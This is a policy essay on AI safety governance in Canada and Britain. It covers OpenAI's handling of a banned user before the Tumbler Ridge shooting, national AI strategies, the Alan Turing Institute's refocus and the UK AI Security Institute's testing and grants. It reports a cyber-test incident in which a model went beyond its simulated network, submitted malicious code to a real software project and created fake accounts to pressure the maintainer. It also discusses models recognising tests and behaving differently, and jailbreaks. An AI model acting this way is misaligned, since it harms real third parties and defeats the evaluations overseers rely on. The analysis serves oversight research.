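On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old shot and killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier for misusing it "in furtherance of violent activities", but had not told the police. OpenAI later wrote to Evan Solomon, the AI minister, that after the shooting it had discovered a second account she had used.

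Solomon met OpenAI executives that month and said afterwards that they had offered "no substantial new safety measures", according to Bloomberg Government's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026). In March he spoke to the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that Altman agreed to set up a direct contact with the federal police and to guide people in distress to local services. By Solomon's account, Altman also agreed to check old cases against the new rules for reporting users to the police, but OpenAI's spokesperson didn't confirm this. Many of the other promises resembled ones the company had already made in its letter.

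OpenAI also promised a report on how its new systems would identify dangerous users, and Solomon said he would ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute to examine it. Accounts of the institute's task vary. According to a Canadian Press story carried by the radio station CKOM, the institute was to examine the company's model. By 10 April, Solomon was saying that the institute had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was writing a report (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols*).

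Access to the model would let the institute's researchers test how ChatGPT responds to someone who describes a planned attack, but they would need the protocols to see how OpenAI decides which conversations a person should read and which cases to report to the police. The protocols matter more here because OpenAI had noticed the danger in June 2025, and the failure was in what it did next.

The question is also difficult. Suppose ten million people use a chatbot and ten of them are planning an attack. A system that catches nine of the ten but wrongly flags one in every thousand other users would produce nine correct warnings and about 10,000 false ones. A stricter threshold would spare most of those people a visit from the police, but it could miss more of the attackers. To advise the minister, the institute would need to know how many accounts OpenAI flags, how many of those its staff review,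 and how often a warning is justified.

Experts disagree about how much monitoring chatbot users should accept. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that few people would want Google to read their emails and report on them, and that he sees little difference with chatbots. Amber Mac, a technology commentator, replied that a chatbot is different because its makers design it to be agreeable and persuasive. Its answers can encourage someone to go further. The institute's researchers could test how often that happens, but they can't decide how much privacy people should give up to prevent it.

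The government does not appear to have published the institute's report. The report may contain details that would help people avoid detection, and the police investigation may have delayed its release. But Solomon promised "accountability", and the public can't judge OpenAI's changes without at least a summary. By the institute's own guidance on reporting tests, the review should describe its methods and the limits of the institute's access.

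Canada's privacy commissioners have legal powers to investigate companies. In May, the federal commissioner and three provincial ones published a joint report finding that OpenAI had failed to respect Canadian privacy laws when it trained ChatGPT, according to paNOW's *OpenAI did not respect Canadian privacy laws in developing ChatGPT, probe finds* (2026). The federal commissioner reports to Parliament, whereas the institute is part of a ministry and was advising its minister. The institute saw OpenAI's protocols because the minister had put pressure on the company, and a company under less pressure could refuse to share them.

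### Safety in "AI for All"

The government published its new strategy in June 2026, four months after the shooting. Riehl (2026), in *Canada's AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending*, gives the total in the title. The main new sums in the strategy are these:

| Purpose | C$ million |
|---|---|
| Computing for small and medium-sized companies | 700 |
| A fund to invest in growing technology companies | 500 |
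| Regional grants for adopting and selling AI | 500 |
| A first "mission" to improve health with AI | 200 |
| Linking and expanding health data | 200 |
| Commercialisation at Amii, Mila and Vector | 130 |
| The Canadian AI Safety Institute | 50 |
| Helping artists and other creators use AI | 50 |
| Digital skills for schoolchildren | 30 |

The safety institute's C$50 million is about 2.2% of Riehl's total. The national AI institutes will receive 2.6 times as much to turn research into products, and companies will receive 14 times as much for computing. Judging by the budget, the government mainly wants Canadians to use AI and Canadian companies to sell it.

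The government wants 60% of businesses to use AI by 2034, up from 12%, and expects up to 250,000 new jobs by 2031. It sets no comparable target for safety, such as a number of models to test before release or a deadline for publishing the results. An evaluator in 2034 will be able to tell whether adoption met its goal but will have little to measure safety against. The earlier phases of the strategy had the same problem.

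Shares of spending can mislead, though, because computers cost more than safety researchers, and a government that cared equally about both would still spend more on computers. The new money doubles the institute's original budget. If it is spread over five years like the original (the strategy gives no period), the institute will have about C$20 million a year while the two grants overlap. The table also leaves out LawZero, which the strategy praises without naming a sum. If Canada pays half of the C$300 million that it and Germany have since offered the laboratory, safety's share of the combined spending rises to about 8%.

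Several other safety commitments come without a dollar figure. The government promises new laws on privacy and online harm, labels for AI-generated content, a certificate for trustworthy AI products and renewed funding for technical standards. It also plans to work with frontier AI companies to protect Canadians from cyber and national security threats. The certificate responds to a request from the October 2025 public consultation, which drew more than 11,000 responses. ISED's *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy* lists risk-based certification among the main themes, alongside strong oversight and enforcement. A certificate helps careful buyers choose a product, but it doesn't constrain companies that don't apply for one.

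Ben Bergen, who heads the Canadian Venture Capital & Private Equity Association, welcomed the plan's "ambition" and said it could attract private money and help companies grow in Canada. According to Global News' *5 things missing from Canada's AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts*, Conservatives and independent experts called it "very short on details". Riehl also found few specifics on privacy or regulation. Both reactions fit the document, since most of its detailed promises are about investment and most of its vague ones are about rules.

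Since June, the institute's visible progress has been mainly diplomatic. In July it agreed to exchange information on risks and methods with its South Korean counterpart (Canadian AI Safety Institute, *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding*, 2026). In October Canada and Britain renewed their partnership, and their institutes will explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests. Staff exchanges could help Canada more than another declaration, because a Canadian researcher who spends a year in London can learn how a larger team tests frontier models.

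Ministers have also become more active. Solomon convened a meeting of like-minded ministers on 18 September, and three days later Prime Minister Mark Carney signed a call for control of frontier AI models at the United Nations, according to Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). In November Canada joined another declaration on AI safety, launched in Paris. A critic quoted in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* suggested that anyone who trusted the industry's voluntary standards should "go talk to the families in Tumbler Ridge".

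## The Alan Turing Institute in Britain

Canada has mostly let its national AI institutes choose their own research, but in July 2025 Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Alan Turing Institute to put defence and national security first and made further investment depend on it. By the end of October the institute had closed, completed or spun out 78 research projects, although it had probably planned many of those cuts before Kyle intervened. Kyle was not trying to promote AI safety, and the institute's work on the social harms of technology seems to have shrunk.

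### From big data to AI

George Osborne, then Britain's finance minister, announced the institute in the 2014 budget, with £42 million over five years. "Big data" was in fashion, and the government had named it one of its "eight great technologies". The institute started in 2015 as the national institute for data science, and the government added AI to its remit in 2017. The essay *How not to build an AI Institute* (2025), which draws on interviews with insiders, academics and officials, argues that the institute's goals were unclear from the start.

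A group of universities founded the institute through a joint venture agreement, which gave every member of its board a veto and involved the board in operational decisions. The main public funder is the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), part of the national funding agency UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024) found that these arrangements slowed change and gave the founders too much influence. The founders had kept their vetoes even after they stopped contributing to core funding. Such a veto probably makes it easier to add projects than to end them, because a university that would lose a project can block the decision.

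The research council's core grant pays for rent, management, computers and part of the research. The institute sought the rest of its funding from partners, many of which had their own subjects in mind. The Lloyd's Register Foundation gave £10 million for data-centric engineering, and one resulting project produced software that Rolls-Royce uses to design jet engines. Britain's intelligence agencies and defence ministry invested in security research, and HSBC and the drug company Roche also had large collaborations with the institute. In the years just before the review, the core grant came one year at a time, which made it risky for the institute to start a long programme of its own.

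The core grant was then about £15 million a year. The reviewers couldn't work out from the institute's documents how it had used the money, so nobody outside the institute could say how much went to any one subject. In its annual report, The Alan Turing Institute (2024) says the research council awarded it £100 million over five years in spring 2024. That is about a third more per year than before.

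### The five-yearly review

The research council's review ran from May to December 2023. *Ten years of Turing* (2025), a set of slides by a Cambridge computer scientist who worked with the institute, criticizes the review for coming two years late. A panel of seven outsiders and an adviser from the research council read the institute's documents and interviewed its staff, partners and critics. Auditors separately examined its governance and finances.

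Of the 61 listed interviewees, 35 held a post, board seat or advisory role at the institute. The other 26 included university researchers, officials, company representatives and the heads of AI institutes in Norway and Spain. That is a wider range than in Canada's 2025 evaluation, whose interviewees all had a part in the strategy. But the list includes nobody from Google DeepMind, the leading AI laboratory in London. Two of the panel's members came from the defence ministry's research laboratory, which is one of the institute's partners.

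Much of the science impressed the panel. Researchers at the institute had worked with Britain's air traffic service on an AI system that can control a section of airspace in live trials. Another team's system, IceNet, forecasts Arctic sea ice six months ahead using a tiny fraction of the computing power that older methods need.

The panel was less sure that the country needed an institute to do all this. It asked whether the research was "additive", which is close to the test of additionality. It thought the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security passed, because the centre brings officials together with researchers from many disciplines, and an ordinary project grant would not easily pay for that. It also praised a laboratory that gathered statisticians from across the country to answer the government's questions about COVID-19. But some academics said that a single university could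 have run the institute's programmes, or that the institute was competing with them for grants. Other interviewees disagreed. The panel had only these opinions as evidence, and the academics who complained had an interest in where the grants went.

Its main worries were governance, strategy, finances, day-to-day operations and relations with other organisations. It told the research council to release further core funding only if the institute met four conditions:

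- a new constitution that ended the founding universities' control;
- a clear account of what its new strategy would achieve;
- a plan saying which activities it would start and which it would stop;
- a financial plan for the next five years.

The panel recommended giving the institute at least £15 million a year if it met certain conditions. The financial auditors gave only "limited assurance", partly because staff had not filled in timesheets consistently and the institute couldn't show that it had charged projects for the hours people actually worked.

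By March 2024 the institute had rewritten its constitution, according to its chief executive, Jean Innes. The universities had kept their vetoes for years but gave them up within months once the core grant depended on it. The research council used this funding pressure to change how the institute made decisions, and a year later Kyle would use the same kind of pressure to change what it studied.

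Safety played little part in the review. The criteria covered responsible innovation, and the panel wanted the institute to apply its own ethics research throughout its programmes. EPSRC did not ask whether anyone at the institute was studying the dangerous abilities of advanced models. The government had just created a separate body for that purpose, and the panel listed it among the organisations whose relationship with the institute was not yet settled.

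### Did the institute miss large language models?

In the summer of 2025, an UnHerd opinion piece said that the institute had failed to prepare the government for major technological developments. *How not to build an AI Institute* had made a similar complaint in May, describing the institute as on the defensive about generative AI in 2023. Both accounts are hostile, but the institute's own choice of highlights supports them.

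Under the heading "Jewels in the Crown", the institute told the review panel that its five most significant activities were data-centric engineering, AI ethics and standards, the partnership with the security agencies, short research events for doctoral students, and an annual conference. The panel picked out five more, including IceNet and a system that predicts which patients will return to hospital. The review doesn't mention language models in its descriptions of these ten activities or anywhere else, although the panel started work about six months after the release of ChatGPT.

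Lists of highlights mostly include finished work, so this one could easily have left out a language project that began in 2022. The institute also had specialists in the subject, and it combined their views in written evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models in September 2023 (The Alan Turing Institute, 2023). That suggests expertise, but answering a parliamentary committee takes far less than running a research programme. Comparing the number of papers on language models from the institute between 2018 and 2022 with the number from Mila or a large British university would give a firmer answer.

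The institute's core grant was £15 million a year, part of which went on rent, so it could not reasonably have been expected to build a rival to ChatGPT. But it could have studied other people's models and warned ministers about what was coming. Its researchers had done that kind of work on earlier systems. In 2019 they published guidance on AI ethics, which a dozen government departments put into practice, and in 2020 they published widely cited guidance on how organisations should explain decisions they make with AI.

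The institute largely agreed with the complaint that it did too much at once. It had worked on several hundred projects in five years. In March 2023 it published a strategy called "Turing 2.0", with three "grand challenges" in defence and national security, the environment, and health care. These narrowed the range of applications, but none was about AI itself or the risks of more capable systems.

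The Alan Turing Institute is now trying to catch up on language models. In October 2026, almost four years after ChatGPT's release, it advertised for a *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling* to lead its work in this area, at a salary of up to £115,000.

### The minister's letter

Kyle's wish for more defence work was already known when he wrote to the institute's chair, Doug Gurr, in July 2025. Employees had alleged earlier that year that he had threatened to withdraw the institute's funding over it, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to 'step up' defence work after government pressure* (2025). His letter asked the institute to "prioritise defence, national security and sovereign capabilities" (Villegas, 2025, *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence*). Sovereign capabilities here means AI that Britain controls itself.

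In the letter, the minister also proposed new leaders who would reflect that focus, and said the institute would have to reorient its other work to support it. BBC News' *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence* reported that further government investment would depend on the institute delivering his vision. The five-year grant was then little more than a year old. The reviewers had recommended a long grant so that the institute could plan ahead, but a minister could still unsettle those plans with a letter.

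Later in July the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, went further and said the government should have the institute "dismantled and rebuilt from the ground up", according to UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ‘ground up’, says think tank* (2025). Staff meanwhile complained to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, alleging a "toxic internal culture". UnHerd attributed the complaint to people whose projects the institute had cut and who might lose their jobs. That gave them a motive to complain, but their claims about the culture could still be true. The commission closed the case in March 2026 after giving the institute formal advice, according to the careers site AcademicJobs' *Alan Turing Institute underperformance review*.

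The institute agreed to Kyle's demand on 15 August, about six weeks after the letter. In September Innes resigned and a reshuffle moved Kyle to another job. Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025) reported that employees wanted the rest of the leadership to leave too. Ministers kept to Kyle's plan after he left. On 18 September Lord Vallance said in an answer to Parliament that the institute still needed to move from "a broad portfolio of projects toward a more focused model", according to Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* page.

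At the end of October the institute announced a programme to protect Britain from "hostile threats" (Booth, 2025, *Leading AI body to focus on protecting the UK from cyber-attacks*). Its main new mission is to develop tools that defend energy, transport and utilities against cyber-attacks. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* reports that the institute closed, completed or spun out 78 projects because they didn't fit the new direction.

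### A new chief and another review

UKRI's midterm review, published in April 2026, found scientific excellence but judged strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* recommended a single mission with "national resilience, security and defence at its core", along with stronger governance, outside scientific advice and a way to measure value for money.

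Two years earlier the research council's panel had supported a strategy that gave health and the environment the same standing as defence. Part of the poor mark for alignment may therefore reflect a change in what the government wanted. The review also made Kyle's preference an official recommendation of the funder, which is more likely to last than a letter from a minister who has since left the post.

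Gurr left at about the same time to chair Britain's competition regulator, according to Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory’*. The new chief executive, George Williamson, used to run the government unit that builds devices for the intelligence agencies. Stan (2026) reports in *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off* that Williamson has made national resilience the institute's main focus, including protecting critical systems and detecting disinformation backed by foreign states.

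Williamson also wants Britain to have some AI it can use without anyone's permission. He warned that political and commercial pressures could cut off access to foreign systems. Four months earlier, in June 2026, the US government had temporarily blocked foreign access to Anthropic's best models. He said the institute can't match the leading companies' budgets but could build smaller models for start-ups.

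UKRI gave the institute until September to produce a plan, which independent assessors would then examine. On 30 November, Times Higher Education reported that reviewers had found "positive progress" (*Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’*, 2026).

### How much the threat changed

The list of 78 projects came less than four months after the letter. A targeted call would barely have had time to collect proposals. A threat to core funding works quickly because the core grant keeps the whole organisation running. A partner can pay for a study of jet engines but is unlikely to also pay for rent and legal fees, so the research council has more power over the institute than its share of the income suggests.

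However, Kyle's letter probably caused only some of the closures. *How not to build an AI Institute* came out two months before the letter and already described plans to cut about a quarter of the projects. AcademicJobs gives the same share for the projects that the institute eventually closed or transferred. If these were the same cuts, the institute had chosen many of the 78 projects before Kyle wrote. Some of the projects had also finished. Defence had been one of the institute's three priorities since 2023, so the letter's main effect was probably to demote the other two.

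The effect on researchers is harder to see, because an institute can change its subject by replacing one team with another, without persuading any scientist to switch. Suppose a statistician who studies unequal access to health care loses her post and takes the project to a British university. The institute has changed direction, but she is still doing the same research in Britain. The projects the institute spun out may well have continued in this way.

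Nobody seems to have published a record of where the staff went. AcademicJobs links up to 140 people to the cuts, but it is a weak source and the number may include some who kept their jobs. UnHerd warned that defence researchers might leave too, in which case the institute would have lost the people it most needed for its new mission. The ministry could cheaply find out where people went by tracking everyone who worked on the 78 projects and checking what they published two years later.

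Safety research probably lost a little overall. According to UnHerd, the cuts affected projects on online safety and health inequality, some of which would count as sociotechnical safety research. The new work on disinformation may replace part of that. Most of the cyber defence programme isn't AI safety research in the sense used here, because it uses AI to protect a power grid from hackers rather than studying what might go wrong with the AI. The institute's work on AI security comes closer, since an attacker who can fool a model can make it fail.

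The institute had little technical research on frontier AI to lose. Its highlights included none before 2025, and Williamson doesn't seem eager to start. He told the Guardian that he had seen no convincing evidence for the percentages that some people in the industry give for the chance of human extinction. He has a point about the precision of those numbers, but a risk can deserve study even when nobody can calculate it. Researchers could study the internals of a small national model, but they can already do that with open models they download.

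The government has put its money for frontier safety elsewhere. In October 2026 it promised the separate AI Security Institute an extra £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That increase alone is larger than the Turing's five-year core grant.

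## Britain's AI Security Institute and its research grants

The British government has given most of its work on frontier AI to the AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 technical staff and tests leading companies' models. The institute also leads the Alignment Project, which has awarded £27 million to 60 research projects on making AI systems act as people intend. The grants brought some economists and physicists into the field, but other recipients had worked on AI safety for years. The institute cannot force a company to hand over a model or fix a flaw.

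### A research body inside a ministry

In spring 2023 the British government gave £100 million to a taskforce on advanced AI, and in November it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute. At the time, the people who knew most about advanced AI worked for the companies selling it, and ministers had few experts of their own. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI.

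The Alan Turing Institute would have been an awkward place for this work because its founding universities still had vetoes in 2023 and it did little research on frontier models. The new institute is a directorate of the science and technology ministry, so ministers can set its direction, or drop a subject, without negotiating with a board of universities.

Peter Kyle used that control in February 2025, five months before his letter to the Turing. He renamed the body the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyber-attacks and help with making weapons, rather than on bias or freedom of speech. Alignment research continued because ministers regard it as a security matter too. When the UK government launched the Alignment Project that July, it presented alignment as part of "safeguarding our national security".

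A ministry is unlikely to match the pay at a frontier AI company, so the UK AI Security Institute competes for staff in other ways. It tells applicants that it can "operate like a startup" and that it offers computing power and priority access to leading models. Universities can rarely offer that access. The institute's recruits include senior people from the University of Oxford, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

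The institute also has direct access to the prime minister. In September 2026 the government appointed Jade Leung vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Two months later the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Andy Burnham, the prime minister, about the growing risks from AI.

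In October 2026, the institute received an extra £120 million for testing, research and technical standards. That is more than twice what Canada has promised its safety institute since 2024, although HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives no period for the money. The same package provides £165 million for protection against biological threats. The package also includes a new laboratory that will get up to £200 million in credits to use AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose models the government most needs to examine.

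### One test from start to finish

The institute's best-documented test went wrong. In July 2026 it was measuring how well Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, could carry out a cyber-attack. The institute depends on companies to provide their models, and this one lacked the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release products, so testers could see what the model could do instead of how often it refused.

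The task was a "capture the flag" exercise, a standard format in computer security. The testers built a simulated network, hid a piece of data in it (the flag) and asked the model to retrieve it. They gave the model internet access because a real attacker would have it. A model can take a different route each time, so they ran the exercise 43 times.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine runs the model went beyond the simulated network and took actions that affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. If the maintainer had agreed, the code could have reached everyone who installed the software. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that the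 actions caused no real-world harm.

Nine out of 43 is 21%, but with so few runs the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. The figure also comes from a single exercise in which the model had internet access and no safeguards, so it is weak evidence of how often the model would do such things for an ordinary customer.

The institute published an incident report on 4 August and paused its riskiest cyber tests. Before resuming them, it restricted internet access, began monitoring runs in real time and reconsidered how it designs its exercises, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Most testing could restart by 1 October, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

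On 23 October the institute and Anthropic each published an analysis of the model's behaviour. The institute's researchers had rebuilt the exercise as a full simulation and run it again. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most marked in Mythos 5.

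The public can learn more about this test than about most. The institute more often publishes combined results. Its first trends report drew on two years of work on more than 30 systems and covered cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). Such reports show how the field is moving, but not always which company's model did badly.

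Anthropic was free to decide what to do with the results. The institute can't require a developer to retrain a model, add safeguards or delay a release. It can tell ministers what it found and, as in this case, publish the results.

### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. If the model behaves differently as a result, the test gives the wrong answer. Suppose a model recognises a share $a$ of tests. It misbehaves at rate $s$ when it recognises a test and at rate $r$ when it believes the situation is real. The tester will then measure

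$$m = a\,s + (1-a)\,r$$

If a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations, never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and recognises 96% of tests, the tester will measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.4%, which is 1/25 of the true rate.

The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. That doesn't mean the model was sure, or that it acted differently. Anthropic has tried to count the cases in which awareness of being evaluated influenced what the model did. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the company's own audits found that it did so in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic model. Cheema complains that the company gives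 almost no estimate of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

Awareness can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. A model that thinks its victims are simulated may attack them when it would have spared real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise against dismissing the July incident on these grounds, since the victims were real and the model's reasons for doubting this were bad. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

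Test awareness is one of several problems for the institute's testers. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) used pre-release model tests to track the properties that let people follow what an AI agent is doing. They found that many of those properties have weakened since May 2026, some faster than they expected. A government that relies on tests has to keep paying for research into testing, and some of that research now takes place outside the institute. The ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, has announced that a British grant supports five researchers there, who will work full time on test awareness for two years.

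### How the Alignment Project chose 60 teams

That grant comes from the Alignment Project, the largest of the institute's three grant schemes. The oldest scheme, for "systemic" safety, funds research on what happens when hospitals, banks or energy companies come to depend on AI. It gave 20 projects up to £200,000 each, about £4 million in all, according to *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects* (Cummings, 2026). The Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offers £50,000 to £200,000 for work on problems such as cyber-attacks and misuse. Applicants must propose research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding", according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*. Few applicants would say that their work will go ahead anyway, so the rule's effect depends on how thoroughly the institute checks their claims.

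The Alignment Project opened in July 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026 new partners had raised that to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI, whose models the institute tests, thus provided about a fifth of the money. The other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, the Canadian and Australian safety institutes, two British research funders and several philanthropies.

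More than 800 teams from 466 institutions in 42 countries applied. They first sent an expression of interest, which the institute judged on relevance, feasibility, innovation, the team's ability and how usable the results would be. It shortlisted 101 teams. Under the scheme's original timetable, each had four weeks to improve its proposal with a research sponsor from the institute. Outside experts and a moderation board assessed the final proposals, and 60 won funding, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The winners work in eight countries, and they include four Canadian teams that CIFAR helps fund.

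The four weeks with a sponsor give the institute more influence over topics than an ordinary targeted call would. Its researchers can tell a statistician which version of her idea would be useful for alignment before she finishes her proposal. But applicants may learn to say what the sponsor wants to hear.

The institute also tried to make the subject easier to enter. It invited people who were "just beginning to explore" these questions and published lists of open problems for particular disciplines, with suggested reading. One problem for economists is what to reward an AI system for when its predictions change what they predict, as when a forecast of a bank run causes one. An economist can start on that question without learning how to train a language model. In Myers's terms, the list reduces the distance between the economist's earlier work and the topic of the grant call.

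The grants range from £50,000 to £1 million and average about £450,000. DIGIT reported at the launch that winners could also apply for computing time, with up to £5 million in cloud credits available across the project. Only about one in 13 applicants won, so money alone doesn't explain how many applied. If American medical research is a guide, odds like that should discourage people from leaving a familiar subject, though an expression of interest takes little time to write.

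In February 2026 the government said that a second round would open that summer. By August the institute no longer expected to hold one that year, though it did expect to offer other academic grants. This makes a lasting shift toward safety research harder to achieve. A professor considering a move to alignment needs some confidence that she will have money for her students in three years, and the roughly 740 teams that were unsuccessful in the first round had reason to expect another chance.

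### Were the winners new to safety?

The institute highlighted three projects to show the range of the 60, and universities have announced others. Here is a rough classification of five teams by their earlier work:

| Winners | Known for | New to safety? |
|---|---|---|
| LawZero (Montreal) | Scientist AI | No |
| Dirk Bergemann (Yale), Stephen Morris (MIT) | Economic theory of incentives and information | Probably |
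| Eva Silverstein, Surya Ganguli (Stanford) | Theoretical physics; theory of neural networks | Silverstein probably, Ganguli no |
| Ben Van Roy, Ramesh Johari, John Duchi (Stanford) | Reinforcement learning, online markets, statistics | Partly |
| Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko, Jonas Geiping (ELLIS, Tübingen) | Security and safety of language models | No |

Bergemann and Morris are the clearest example of steering. They study how to design rules, such as those of an auction, so that people with private information and their own goals still produce a good result. For the Alignment Project, they will treat an AI system as one of the players. They will also study "memory design", or what an AI system should remember or deliberately forget. People can't forget on command, so this work adds to economics too. Bergemann and Morris are applying their existing methods to a new subject, which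 is probably the easiest kind of move for an established scientist.

Silverstein's project is harder to classify. She and G. Bruno De Luca developed an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model during training) whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, with the aim of making it easier to predict which of many possible solutions training will reach. The team will test whether this also lets them steer a model toward better-aligned solutions. Without that test, the project would be ordinary research on training rather than safety research. Her partner, Ganguli, had received alignment funding before. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists him among the recipients of a $16.6 million round of grants in April 2022.

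Van Roy's group will build a general mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned system that poses a catastrophic risk, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. Duchi will lead a second project, with Johari, on what data an AI agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences. Both projects build on the team's expertise in learning and statistics, so they are a moderate departure from its earlier work.

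The grants to LawZero and Tübingen went to people who were already committed to safety research. LawZero already had private donors, and Andriushchenko had worked with the institute's staff in 2024 on a test of whether AI agents carry out harmful requests. Yoshua Bengio, LawZero's founder, sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, but the reviewers and the moderation board assessed the proposals. Canada's programme has a similar overlap.

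These five teams aren't a random sample, and the institute had reason to publicize its most surprising winners. But the scheme is unusually well suited to evaluation, because 41 teams reached the shortlist and refined their proposals with a sponsor but weren't funded. Comparing their later papers with the winners' would be much more informative than the same comparison for the National Science Foundation's 11 awards, and the institute already has the names.

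It is also unclear how much of the £27 million is new to the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, the largest private funder of such work and the site's own main backer, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. At the exchange rate Transformer used, £27 million is about three times as much. But two of the Alignment Project's backers, Anthropic and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, were already paying for safety research, so part of what they gave may have moved from one safety project to another. The contributions from the British and Australian governments, Microsoft and Amazon are more likely to be new money.

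### A larger bet on one idea

Another British agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has put more than twice as much money into a single approach. ARIA, which backs risky research, announced its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in 2024. The programme's director, David Dalrymple, wanted AI systems to come with mathematical guarantees instead of test results.

For example, an AI system might run an electricity grid. Engineers would first write a mathematical model of the grid, with help from AI, and a precise statement of what must not happen, such as a hospital losing power. The AI system would then propose a way to run the grid, with a proof that the chance of breaking that rule is below an agreed limit. A much simpler program would check the proof and reject any plan that lacks a valid one. It would not matter whether the AI system behaves differently when tested,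 because the checker examines only the proof.

The guarantee is only as reliable as the model of the grid. If the engineers forget that people switch on air conditioning in a heatwave, the hospital can lose power even though the proof is valid. Electricity at least follows well-known equations, but nobody can write a comparable model of a conversation between a chatbot and a distressed teenager, or of everything an AI agent might do on the internet. The programme could therefore succeed in power stations and factories and still do little about the general-purpose models that the AI Security Institute tests.

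ARIA lets its directors drop or redirect parts of a programme as they learn, which is useful because an idea may turn out to be wrong, or commercial AI can improve faster than expected and leave a plan without a purpose. The Alignment Project handles the same uncertainty by spreading its money across 60 projects. Most of them could fail without affecting the others, but none has enough money to build a large system. Britain funds both approaches, and ARIA is a partner in the Alignment Project.

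### Influence without legal power

The government's main evidence that the institute makes models safer is that its testers took longer to find "universal jailbreaks", general methods of getting round a model's safety rules, in newer models. The time needed rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The institute works with companies on their safeguards, so it probably deserves some credit. But the companies also employ their own testers and lose business when their models misbehave, and every system the institute tested still had a way round its rules. Much better evidence would be a list of the flaws the institute reported, with the date of each and whether the company fixed it before release, which the institute could publish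 without the technical details.

The staff are a clearer case of influence over research, though joining the institute doesn't always change what they work on. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, came from the leading AI laboratories, but he had already published work on alignment in 2018, which the institute includes in its reading list for economists, so he didn't change subject when he moved. Someone who used to make models more capable and now tests them for the government is stronger evidence of influence. The last job title of each of the 100 or so recruits would be enough to count such people.

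Other groups can use the institute's methods because it has released Inspect, its software for running tests, and, in June 2026, parts of the other tools behind its evaluations. It has also published in *Science* on how chatbots persuade people. Its agreements with several other countries' institutes should help the methods spread.

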